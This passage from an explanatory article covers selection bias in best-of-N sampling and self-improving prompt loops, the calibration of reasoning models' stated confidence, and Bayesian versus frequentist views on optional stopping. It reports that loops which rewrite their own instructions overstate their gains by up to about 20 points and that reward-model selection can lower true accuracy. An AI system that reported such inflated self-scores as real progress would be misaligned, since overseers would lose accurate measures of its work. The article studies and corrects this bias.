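If the averages are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is about 7. It rises to about 3,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25.

This sensitivity helps to reconcile two sets of measurements. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong ones often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew, which they take as evidence that such failures are frequent. Gui and colleagues found them to be rare, but with only 32 answers per question. In 6 of 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six involved the Python tasks in MBPP+. With one reward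 model, InternLM2-7B, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points as N went from 1 to 32. On mathematics, accuracy did not reliably decline with up to 256 candidates for four reward models that were given both question and answer. At the values of N that most people use, then, a decline looks like an exception, and developers should check for it mainly in code. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite set of candidates can rule out a decline at larger N.

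Yano and colleagues turned their formula into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. After at least 32 candidates, the software fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. It stops if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the estimated catch-up point has passed. With the reward model most prone to the problem, this rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy declined, and it used fewer samples. It didn't raise accuracy elsewhere. The rule depends on right answers having the higher average score, which the software can't verify.

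### A model that rewrites its own instructions

A system that proposes changes to itself and keeps whichever scores best is also picking the highest score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The software scored each version on a set of test questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. It reused the same questions in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang measured how good the instructions really were on another 600 questions that played no part in the selection.

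The main study, whose hypotheses Hu and Tang fixed in advance, covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on the 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages, the loops with 16 questions raised their scores on those questions by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, which is indistinguishable from no change.

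Hu and Tang compared this with a noise model much like the one above. It adds an error that all four rewrites share, since the software compares them with the same current instruction. The model's estimates of how much rewrites help or harm came from a separate pilot. For changes adopted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the true gain as follows, in percentage points:

| Selection questions | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
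|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The close match at 16 questions is partly luck, because errors in different settings cancelled out. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points, but the observed figure was 12.9. On TREC, a question-classification task, it predicted 5.9 for the smaller Qwen model, but the observed figure was 1.9. When a change replaced an already selected instruction, its gain was overstated by less than the model predicted (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 questions). This is probably because the current instruction had itself been selected partly because of a lucky score, which the new version had to beat.

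Stricter rules for adopting a change helped in only one situation. After the first round, most rewrites were harmful, so adopting every rewrite that scored higher on 16 fresh questions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision. A Bayesian rule that adopted a change only if its expected true gain was positive did 0.77 points better, and a significance test with a tuned threshold did 0.68 points better. Both did better mainly because they adopted changes less often, in 8% and 6% of decisions respectively instead of 44%.

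No rule reliably beat the simple one over whole runs with reused questions. The Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind it, a borderline result. A conventional 5% significance test lost 7 and 12 points on TREC with the two model sizes, because with 16 questions it almost never adopted anything. More selection questions helped on TREC, where going from 16 to 256 raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but they made no clear difference on GSM8K's math problems.

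Hu and Tang found the same overstatement when they ran GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts, starting from programs it had already improved. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied further gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Correcting the winner's score

One remedy is **shrinkage**, which moves the winner's score towards the average by the fraction that is probably error. In the first example this fraction is one half, so shrinkage lowers the best of ten from 2.2 to 1.1 and the best of a hundred from 3.5 to 1.8, matching their true quality. The fraction depends on the two variances, not on the number of candidates, N.

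When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the reported scores but not the winner. Consistent with this, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting the scores on language model leaderboards reduced the inflation but left nearly tied models hard to rank. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the winner. If quality has mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 3.5 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.7.

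The right amount of shrinkage for extreme scores depends on what usually causes them. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) shrink extreme results from online experiments at Meta less than other results, because they worry that uniform shrinkage will hide rare, large successes. With both variances at 1, their method would reduce a score of 10 to 9.6, while uniform shrinkage would reduce it to 5. This is sensible if very high scores usually reflect real effects. If the errors are heavy-tailed, as in Gui and colleagues' analysis, even 5 may be far too high. An online experiment averages over many users, which makes its errors roughly normal, but a reward model's score for a single answer isn't averaged this way, so its errors need not be.

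The other remedy is to score the winner again and discard the score that won. This doesn't require knowing the variances. The new error averages zero, so the new score for the best of a hundred averages 1.8, the same as its true quality. But a single new score typically misses the true quality by 1, compared with 0.7 for the shrunken score. In this example, the best estimate is the sum of the original and new scores divided by three, which typically misses by 0.6.

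Re-scoring works only if the second score's error is independent of the first's. If half of the error variance comes from a fixed bias in the judge, such as favoring confident prose, the second score of the best of a hundred will average 2.7 instead of 1.8. An instruction or a program can be re-scored on new test questions. For a single answer to a single question, running the same judge again may repeat the mistake, so the second score should come from a different kind of check.

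Hu and Tang tested both remedies, shrinkage and re-scoring, on 151 runs with 16 selection questions, where the average true gain was 6.2 points. They estimated the shrinkage from each loop's own records, and they re-scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used.

| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement (points) | Typical error (points) | Extra evaluations |
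|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 10.8 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 128 |

Shrinkage did well on average but corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks. Testing on fresh questions removed the bias and took about a tenth as much compute as the search. But its typical error was nearly as large as the average gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

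## The case that longer thinking makes confidence more accurate

In a chain of thought, failed attempts stay in the text, so the model can take them into account when it states its confidence. The arguments so far assume that these attempts disappear and only the winning answer remains. A person who tries to recall a name and comes up with three candidates discovers that they don't know it. People who hold the second position think that exploring alternatives similarly shows a model where it is unsure, so its stated confidence moves closer to its real chance of being right.

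In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked a reasoning model's confidence as it worked out who set up the Athenian council of 500. They interrupted the model throughout its chain of thought, each time making it answer immediately and state its confidence. It always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. One correct answer can't show whether such swings make confidence more accurate, so the researchers also compared models over thousands of questions.

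### Ranking answers and getting the percentages right

The comparison used three measures, which can give conflicting results. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives its right answers 95% and its wrong answers 85%.

**Expected calibration error** groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. It is zero for the first model and 0.21 for the second. **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for the first model, which is the level of chance, and 1 for the second, which is the maximum. The **Brier score** averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so it penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate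 right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.160 and the second 0.147.

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, where reasoning barely changes accuracy. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The models worked out an answer, assessed their confidence in it, and chose one of ten confidence labels, each with a percentage range.

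The reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, by the paper's count. The full tables support only 32, because one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, had a slightly higher calibration error than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. The main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimals on all six datasets. This is probably a copying error, which would leave results for only five distinct reasoning models, but the overall pattern is still strong.

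Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better confidence estimates. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of questions correctly, against 64% for the non-reasoning GLM-4. Yet its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). A calibration error of 0.2 is still large. The reasoning models rarely chose a confidence label below 55%, even on questions they got wrong about half the time.

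The results also depended on how the models expressed their confidence. When they wrote a number instead of choosing a label, all four reasoning models in that test still had a higher AUROC on NonambigQA, but only one had a clearly lower calibration error. GLM-Z1's error was much worse than GLM-4's, at 0.306 against 0.217. Reasoning therefore improved the ranking of answers more dependably than it improved the percentages. Good ranking means that a useful confidence cutoff for stopping the search may exist, but not that the cutoff is 90%.

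### What the alternatives contribute

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in training as well as thinking. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its thinking on and off. When Yoon and colleagues asked it for verbal confidence labels without percentages, turning thinking on cut its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

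They also cut chains of thought at every tenth of their length and made the models answer at each point. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' accuracy stayed fairly stable while their confidence estimates improved steadily on almost every measure. Writing more text was evidently not enough to produce this effect, since ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

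To see which part of the text mattered, the researchers removed one element at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, using GPT-4.1 for the subtler edits. The model then answered again from the edited text.

| Chain of thought | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
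| No discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Explicit discussion of confidence made little difference. Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the model became more overconfident, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were usually right. Removing the alternatives from the chain of thought harmed calibration most, leaving the model slightly worse calibrated on TriviaQA than with no chain of thought.

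However, that edit kept only the text that supported the final answer. In one example, the model originally considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway in its chain of thought about the Order of the Elephant, but the edit removed those countries and the hedges, leaving only Denmark. Such a one-sided account might make any reader overconfident. The experiment shows that the model uses the alternatives in its text, but not that exploring more of them would make its confidence even more accurate.

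Three ordinary models also improved on every measure on both factual datasets after the researchers showed them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking. GLM-4 gained the most on TriviaQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

### Confidence as a summary of the answers explored

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested an explanation for results like these. A model might have an inner sense of certainty that it can report directly, or it might first have to generate possible answers and judge how much they vary. They tested the same R1-Distill-Qwen model, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, on 270 questions, using budget forcing to hold it to a fixed reasoning budget.

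For comparison, they used **semantic entropy**, which directly measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers a question ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and one bit if they split evenly between two answers. High entropy suggests the answer may be wrong.

| | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, math | AUROC, math |
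|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no thinking | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of thinking | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The last two methods use roughly the same number of tokens. On factual questions, thinking hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence nearly as good at flagging wrong answers as semantic entropy. On mathematics, stated confidence took about 3,500 tokens to match semantic entropy, although the thinking also doubled accuracy.

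With a few hundred tokens of thinking, the model was still overconfident by roughly 26 points, even though its AUROC had risen from 0.56 to 0.80. It got 63% of the questions right, but its average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, which implies an overall average of about 89%.

Podolak and Verma then gave the chains of thought to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in each text and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each one. They took a more even spread of estimates to mean that DeepSeek's answer was more uncertain. With 3,400 tokens of thinking, the resulting uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.841 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

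An outside reader who used only the spread of candidate answers did about as well as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's stated confidence may largely summarize that spread. The reader should have done worse if the confidence came from an internal signal that the reader couldn't see. On this account, confidence would be low when the chain of thought keeps switching between Cambridge and London, and high when it mentions only Cambridge.

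Another possible explanation for this result is that the reader picked up DeepSeek's remarks about its confidence instead of the variety of answers. The instructions told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the paper's sample text includes the remark "My confidence is high". But removing the discussion of confidence did little harm in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, so such remarks are less likely to be the whole explanation. The reader may also have known some of the answers.

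Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report. Their experiment can't establish that, because an internal signal that Cambridge is doubtful might be what leads the model to bring up London. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal activations before and after it was taught to state its confidence more accurately, and concluded that the underlying signal was already there before the training. If so, thinking puts some of that signal into words.

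The difference matters when every line of reasoning makes the same mistake. If confidence only summarizes the variety of answers explored, a model that miscounts the r's in "raspberry" the same way every time will have high confidence in the wrong number. Confidence based on an internal signal might still be lower.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates a model's confidence before thinking from its confidence afterwards, because the model can judge a particular answer only once it has reached one. Before that, it can estimate only whether it is likely to solve the question. The method trains each estimate against its own target, and it improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy. Good estimates before thinking would let the system in the earlier retry example decline the unsolvable questions before a wrong answer had twenty chances to pass.

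### Comparing one answer with another

A model can also find where it might be wrong by comparing separate samples. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 200 answers to each question, checked each answer up to 50 times, and used the average scores to pick the best. If the top three answers had nearly equal scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

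On 15 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method solved eight, majority voting solved four, and a single attempt solved one. On one problem, 124 of the 200 samples gave the answer 1, and only one sample gave the correct answer, 601. Gemini's checks gave the correct sample a score of 98% and gave no sample that answered 1 a score above 36%.

On questions with at least one right candidate, the verifier was more likely to choose a right answer when there were more candidates, even though it had more wrong answers to reject. The researchers call this implicit scaling. They attribute it to larger pools being more likely to contain a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. In this part of the study, the verifier checked one answer at a time, so comparison played no role. By design, the measurement leaves out questions with no right candidate, which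 caused most of the false claims in the retry example.

Comparing solutions also helps models find errors. Models often miss an error when they read a whole solution but can find it if someone tells them where to look. A step where two solutions diverge is a good place to look, because at least one of them is usually wrong there. Adding the pairwise comparisons raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 out of 500 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on another mathematics test. Without the comparisons, the method did slightly worse on MATH than majority voting, which got 460.

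A simple calculation shows how comparison could lower the false acceptance rate as the pool grows. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers when it sees them alone. (Gemini accepted 17% on hard MATH problems.) Each other candidate has a 60% chance of containing the same error. If at least one candidate doesn't, the disagreement lets the verifier catch three-quarters of the errors it would have missed. With N candidates, the chance that all the others share the error is 0.6ᴺ⁻¹, so the false acceptance rate is

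0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6ᴺ⁻¹).

The table shows what happens on a question where every candidate is wrong, treating the verifier's decisions as independent.

| Candidates | False acceptance rate with comparison | Chance that some wrong answer passes, with comparison | Same chance without comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 30% | 67% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 64% | 99% |

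Comparison cuts the false acceptance rate by three quarters, yet the chance of a false claim still more than triples. To keep that chance from rising, the false acceptance rate must fall roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. Here it can't go below 5%, because the verifier still misses a quarter of the errors it would otherwise accept, even when the candidates' disagreements show where to check. If every disagreement exposed the error, the chance of a false claim would be 12% with five candidates and almost zero with twenty. If all the candidates shared the same error, comparison wouldn't lower the false acceptance rate.

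The experiment by Zhao and colleagues at Google did not test this kind of rejection. Its pairwise tournament always picks a winner, even if every candidate is wrong. The results therefore show better choices among answers, but they do not show fewer false acceptances on unsolvable questions.

Some models were also poor at comparing answers. The researchers built a test from difficult cases, each with one right and one wrong answer, and told the models that at least one was right. Guessing would identify the right answer 50% of the time. GPT-4o scored 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, and the reasoning model o1-preview 85%. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80%, against 58% for the ordinary version. When judging single answers from the same test, o1-preview accepted every right answer and 31% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 77% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones.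 An acceptance from GPT-4o was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was right. These models are now old, but the gap between the reasoning models and the others supports the view that thinking improves judgement as well as answers.

### From some thinking to much more

Most of this evidence compares thinking with no thinking, or the end of a normal chain of thought with its beginning. A developer deciding whether to raise a reasoning budget from 3,000 tokens to 30,000 needs a different comparison. When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point, calibration on NonambigQA did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity. Podolak and Verma found that most of the improvement in AUROC came within the first 500 tokens. Other studies find that confidence can rise faster than accuracy as thinking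 gets longer.

Podolak and Verma also fixed each budget in advance, so the model's confidence didn't affect when it stopped. A model that uses its own confidence to decide when to stop will stop when that confidence is high, and some of those moments may be temporary peaks like the ones in the Cleisthenes example. Confidence that is accurate at a fixed length may not be accurate at those moments.

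Results for current models at different effort levels give a rough idea of the effect of extending thinking that is already long. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is an independent test of factual knowledge. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, so accuracy minus the net score is the false-claim rate. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from an earlier version of the test, which included easier questions.

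| Model and effort level | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% |

More effort gave slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones. By contrast, the smaller gpt-oss-20b at higher effort made most of its new errors on questions it had previously declined to answer. But the published scores are rounded, so a one-point difference in wrong answers may not be real. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. The test records whether a model abstains, not how confident it is, so these results can't show whether overconfidence changed.

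They also cover only the top of the effort range. On a broader set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort. Comparing wrong answers and abstentions across the whole range would be a much better test of the second position.

Comparisons between successive models are less useful because their training differs too. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the earlier test's questions right and about 23.8% wrong, while its predecessor, Fable 5, got 65.4% right and 22.0% wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, likewise abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on the broader tests, but that doesn't show that the extra thinking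 made it more willing to answer.

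## The case that a calibrated reasoner need not correct for search

A model that stops reasoning when its confidence reaches 95% stops at its most confident point so far. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would err over repeated use, see this as a reason to distrust the 95%. Many Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as data arrive, see no problem as long as the 95% accurately summarized the evidence. Statisticians have argued over this since the 1940s.

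### One dataset, two reasons for stopping

Suppose a medical researcher compares two equally good treatments, tests for a difference at the 5% level at regular intervals, and stops at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of a false positive:

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
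| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Ten looks at one growing dataset give a lower chance because each look shares most of its data with the one before. Frequentists correct for the repeated looks by using a stricter threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

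Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, use an example that makes this remedy look strange. A scientist brings a statistician 100 measurements whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. If the scientist would have taken another 100 measurements, the plan allowed two looks at the data, so the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors and the result is no longer significant. The scientist's intention to collect more data has changed the conclusion, even though no more data were collected.

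Berger and Wolpert defend the **stopping rule principle**, which holds that the reason for ending an experiment is irrelevant to what its data show. George Barnard proposed it in the late 1940s because he was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions. The statistician L. J. Savage thought it "patently wrong" when he heard it from Barnard in 1952, but later found it "patently right" (reprinted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, 2018).

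The principle follows from how Bayesians update. To get the posterior odds of a claim, they multiply its prior odds by the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the data if the claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. If a stopping rule depends only on the data, then given those data, the probability of stopping is the same whether the claim is true or false. That probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels.

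The stopping rule does matter if it depends on the truth in some way other than through the evidence the reasoner has seen, as *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) explains. For example, if a developer gives longer reasoning budgets to questions that human experts got wrong, the budget is itself evidence that the question is hard.

Frequentists still disagree. The blog Error Statistics (2025) objects that a likelihood ratio measures only how well two hypotheses fit the data, not how reliable that comparison is. A researcher who can keep going until the result is significant is certain to report a significant result, and frequentists want the analysis to reflect that.

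### Why the 95% survives

The Bayesian guarantee has a short proof. Suppose a reasoner's confidence is a true posterior, meaning that across all the occasions on which it has seen exactly the same evidence, its answer is right as often as its confidence implies. If we group the claims it makes on reaching 95% confidence by the evidence it had seen, at least 95% of the claims in each group are right, so at least 95% of all the claims are right. This holds however long the reasoner searches and however eagerly it stops, as long as its stopping rule uses only the evidence it has seen.

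For example, suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the reasoner can check it as often as it likes. Each check is favourable with probability 2/3 if the answer is right and 1/3 if it is wrong, independently of the others. A favourable check therefore doubles the odds that the answer is right, and an unfavourable one halves them. The reasoner stops when favourable checks lead by five, which puts the odds at 32 to 1 and its confidence at 97%. A right answer always reaches that lead eventually. A wrong one reaches it with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, because its checks are more often unfavourable. So the reasoner makes 32 right claims for every wrong one, as its confidence implies.

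*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated a well-known simulation of this result by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. The simulation ran 40,000 experiments, half with no real effect, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended at given odds, the ratio of real effects to null effects matched those odds.

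A calibrated reasoner must still take its failed attempts into account. In the earlier retry example, where half of the 100 questions were unsolvable, the verifier rejects 47.5% of attempts on a solvable question and 95% on an unsolvable one, so each rejection halves the odds that the question is solvable. A calibrated reasoner's confidence in an answer that passes would fall from 87% on the first attempt to 80% on the second and 69% on the third. If it answered only when at least 75% confident, it would give up after two rejections. It would answer about 44 of the 100 questions and get 85% of those right.

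The first and third positions therefore use the same arithmetic. A fixed label such as "87% confident" needs a correction for the number of attempts, but a reasoner that has already counted the attempts as evidence would be correcting twice if it applied one.

### Choosing the winner after seeing the scores

Philip Dawid raised the same issue for selection in 1994. Suppose a trial compares several crop varieties and the researcher reports the one with the highest yield. A frequentist adjusts the estimate because the winner was probably lucky. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian's posterior already accounts for all the data, so it is the same whether the researcher picked that variety beforehand or because it came top. This is also why the right amount of shrinkage didn't depend on N in the earlier best-of-N example.

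Senn (2008) illustrated the point in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* with simulated tests of ten drugs. In 500 runs he looked at a drug chosen at random, and in another 500 at the drug with the largest measured effect. The measured effects were higher in the second group, but for drugs with the same measured effect, the expected true effect was the same in both groups, at about a fifth of the measured effect.

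This is because the Bayesian in this example knows exactly how true effects vary from drug to drug. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) likens this to having already studied thousands of drugs in enormous samples. Results for nine more drugs are worthless by comparison.

People rarely know the prior fully, so Senn's 2008 paper also considers drugs from one chemical family whose average effect is unknown. Suppose the best drug scores 3 and the others average 1. With a fully known prior, the estimate for the best drug in his example is 2. If all the drugs in the family have the same true effect, his formula gives 1.6 when there is one other drug, 1.3 when there are four and 1.0 when there are 99. The estimate now depends on the number of drugs because each of the others is evidence about the best one. Repeated attempts at one question are like drugs from one family because they share the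 question's difficulty.

Senn's 2013 post also describes a case where even a Bayesian with a known prior must allow for selection. A researcher takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average, discarding the other nine groups' evidence about the same drug. Mudd and colleagues make a similar distinction for online experiments. Their method needs no extra adjustment when a team tests many different product changes and launches the winners, but it does when a team tests a single change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the successful tests.

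Best-of-N may or may not need a correction, depending on what is being selected. Picking the best of ten different answers is like launching the best of ten product changes, and needs no correction if the scores are independent and the prior is right. A correction is needed when a judge is asked about one answer ten times and only the most favourable verdict is kept, which is like reporting only the best group of measurements.

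### What a wrong prior costs

Berger and Wolpert concede that a Bayesian's claims of accuracy hold in the long run only if the prior assumptions are correct. Suppose a reasoner assumes that half of the candidate answers it considers are right. It claims an answer when the likelihood ratio reaches 19, which turns even odds into 19 to 1, or 95%. If only 1% of the candidates are right, the true odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 19 to 99, so only about 16% of its claims are right.

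In a batch of 10,000 candidates, 100 would be right and 9,900 wrong. If the search continues long enough for every right answer to reach the threshold, about one in 19 of the wrong ones will reach it too. The reasoner would then state 95% confidence in 100 right answers and about 521 wrong ones. To be right 95% of the time at this base rate, it would have to wait for a likelihood ratio of 1,881.

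A reasoner that collected a fixed amount of evidence and happened to end with a ratio of 19 would be equally overconfident, so stopping early doesn't cause this error. But stopping early can make the effects of a wrong prior worse. De Heide and Grünwald simulated tests of a fertilizer with a modest, fixed effect, using a standard prior that allows for huge effects. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample of ten, but clearly too high when the simulated researcher stopped at favourable odds. Dawid similarly wrote in 2013 that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can leave the answer's sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated".

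One way to test whether people believe a prior is to offer them a bet based on it. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians about a standard prior for the bias of a coin, which makes extremely biased coins about ten times as likely as nearly fair ones. Under that prior, it is a good bet to win 11 cents if the coin is extremely biased and lose a dollar if it is nearly fair. Most of them refused the bet, although they were willing to use the prior in their analyses. A language model never writes down its prior, but if developers train it mostly on questions that have findable answers, it might treat other questions as if they had findable answers too.

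Frequentist guarantees don't depend on the base rate, but they are weaker. Berger and Wolpert describe a test that rejects 1% of true null hypotheses and only 1% of false ones. If half of the null hypotheses are true, half of the test's rejections are mistakes, even though its significance level is 1%. A correct posterior, by contrast, directly limits the share of rejections that are mistakes.

Bayesian stopping needs extra care when success rates are low, even when it is used for a harmless purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a model once its score is precise enough, whether the score is high or low. In nine validation settings, the tool cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed no score by more than about two percentage points. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires an estimate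 five times as precise before it stops, because stopping early could miss a rare success.

### When thinking only looks like evidence

A wrong likelihood can do more damage than a wrong prior, because longer search makes the error worse. Suppose the earlier reasoner, which stops when favourable checks outnumber unfavourable ones by five, uses worthless checks that come out favourable half the time whether the answer is right or wrong. It still doubles its odds that the answer is right after each favourable check.

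| Checks allowed | Share of wrong answers that reach 97% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| No limit | 100% |

Right answers reach the threshold at the same rate as wrong ones, so the claims are right only as often as the answers were before any checking. The repeated significance tests show the same pattern. Here it arises in a reasoner that follows the Bayesian rule and errs only in judging how much evidence its checks provide. The third position therefore depends on whether further thinking provides evidence.

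For one kind of question, Zhao and colleagues, in their study of reasoning models, prove that it can't be. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no general pattern or other fact helps to predict. A model can ask itself about the birthday a thousand times, in any words, and take a vote. Everything it produces still comes from the fixed trained model. If A is the true answer, M the trained model, T everything it writes and R its final answer, then

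information in R about A ≤ information in T about A ≤ information in M about A.

"Information" here is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is a case of the **data-processing inequality**, the standard result that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If the training data contained nothing about the birthday, all three quantities are zero. Each of the 365 dates then has a probability of about 0.3% however long the model thinks, so any higher confidence in a date is a mistake.

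The theorem allows for some benefit from thinking about such a question. If the model comes up with several different dates, its confidence in each should fall towards 0.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that thinking can make stated confidence more accurate on factual questions.

### Recall, deduction and fresh observation

Mathematics seems to contradict the theorem, since models clearly benefit from thinking there. Zhao and colleagues reply that the information was already available and the model needed computation to extract it. They are right, but this shows how little the information measure captures about reasoning. An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power would know immediately whether 8,633 is prime, because the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, but a reasoner with limited computation has to work it out.

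About one in nine numbers near 8,633 is prime. If a reasoner finds that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 8,633, the probability that it is prime rises to about a half. If no prime up to 47 divides it, the probability is about 80%. These checks use no outside information, but they are evidence because most composite numbers of this size are divisible by one of those primes. The proof about stopping applies here too. About 80% of the numbers that pass the same checks are prime, so a reasoner that stops there and claims 80% confidence is calibrated, even though it would be wrong about 8,633, which is 89 × 97.

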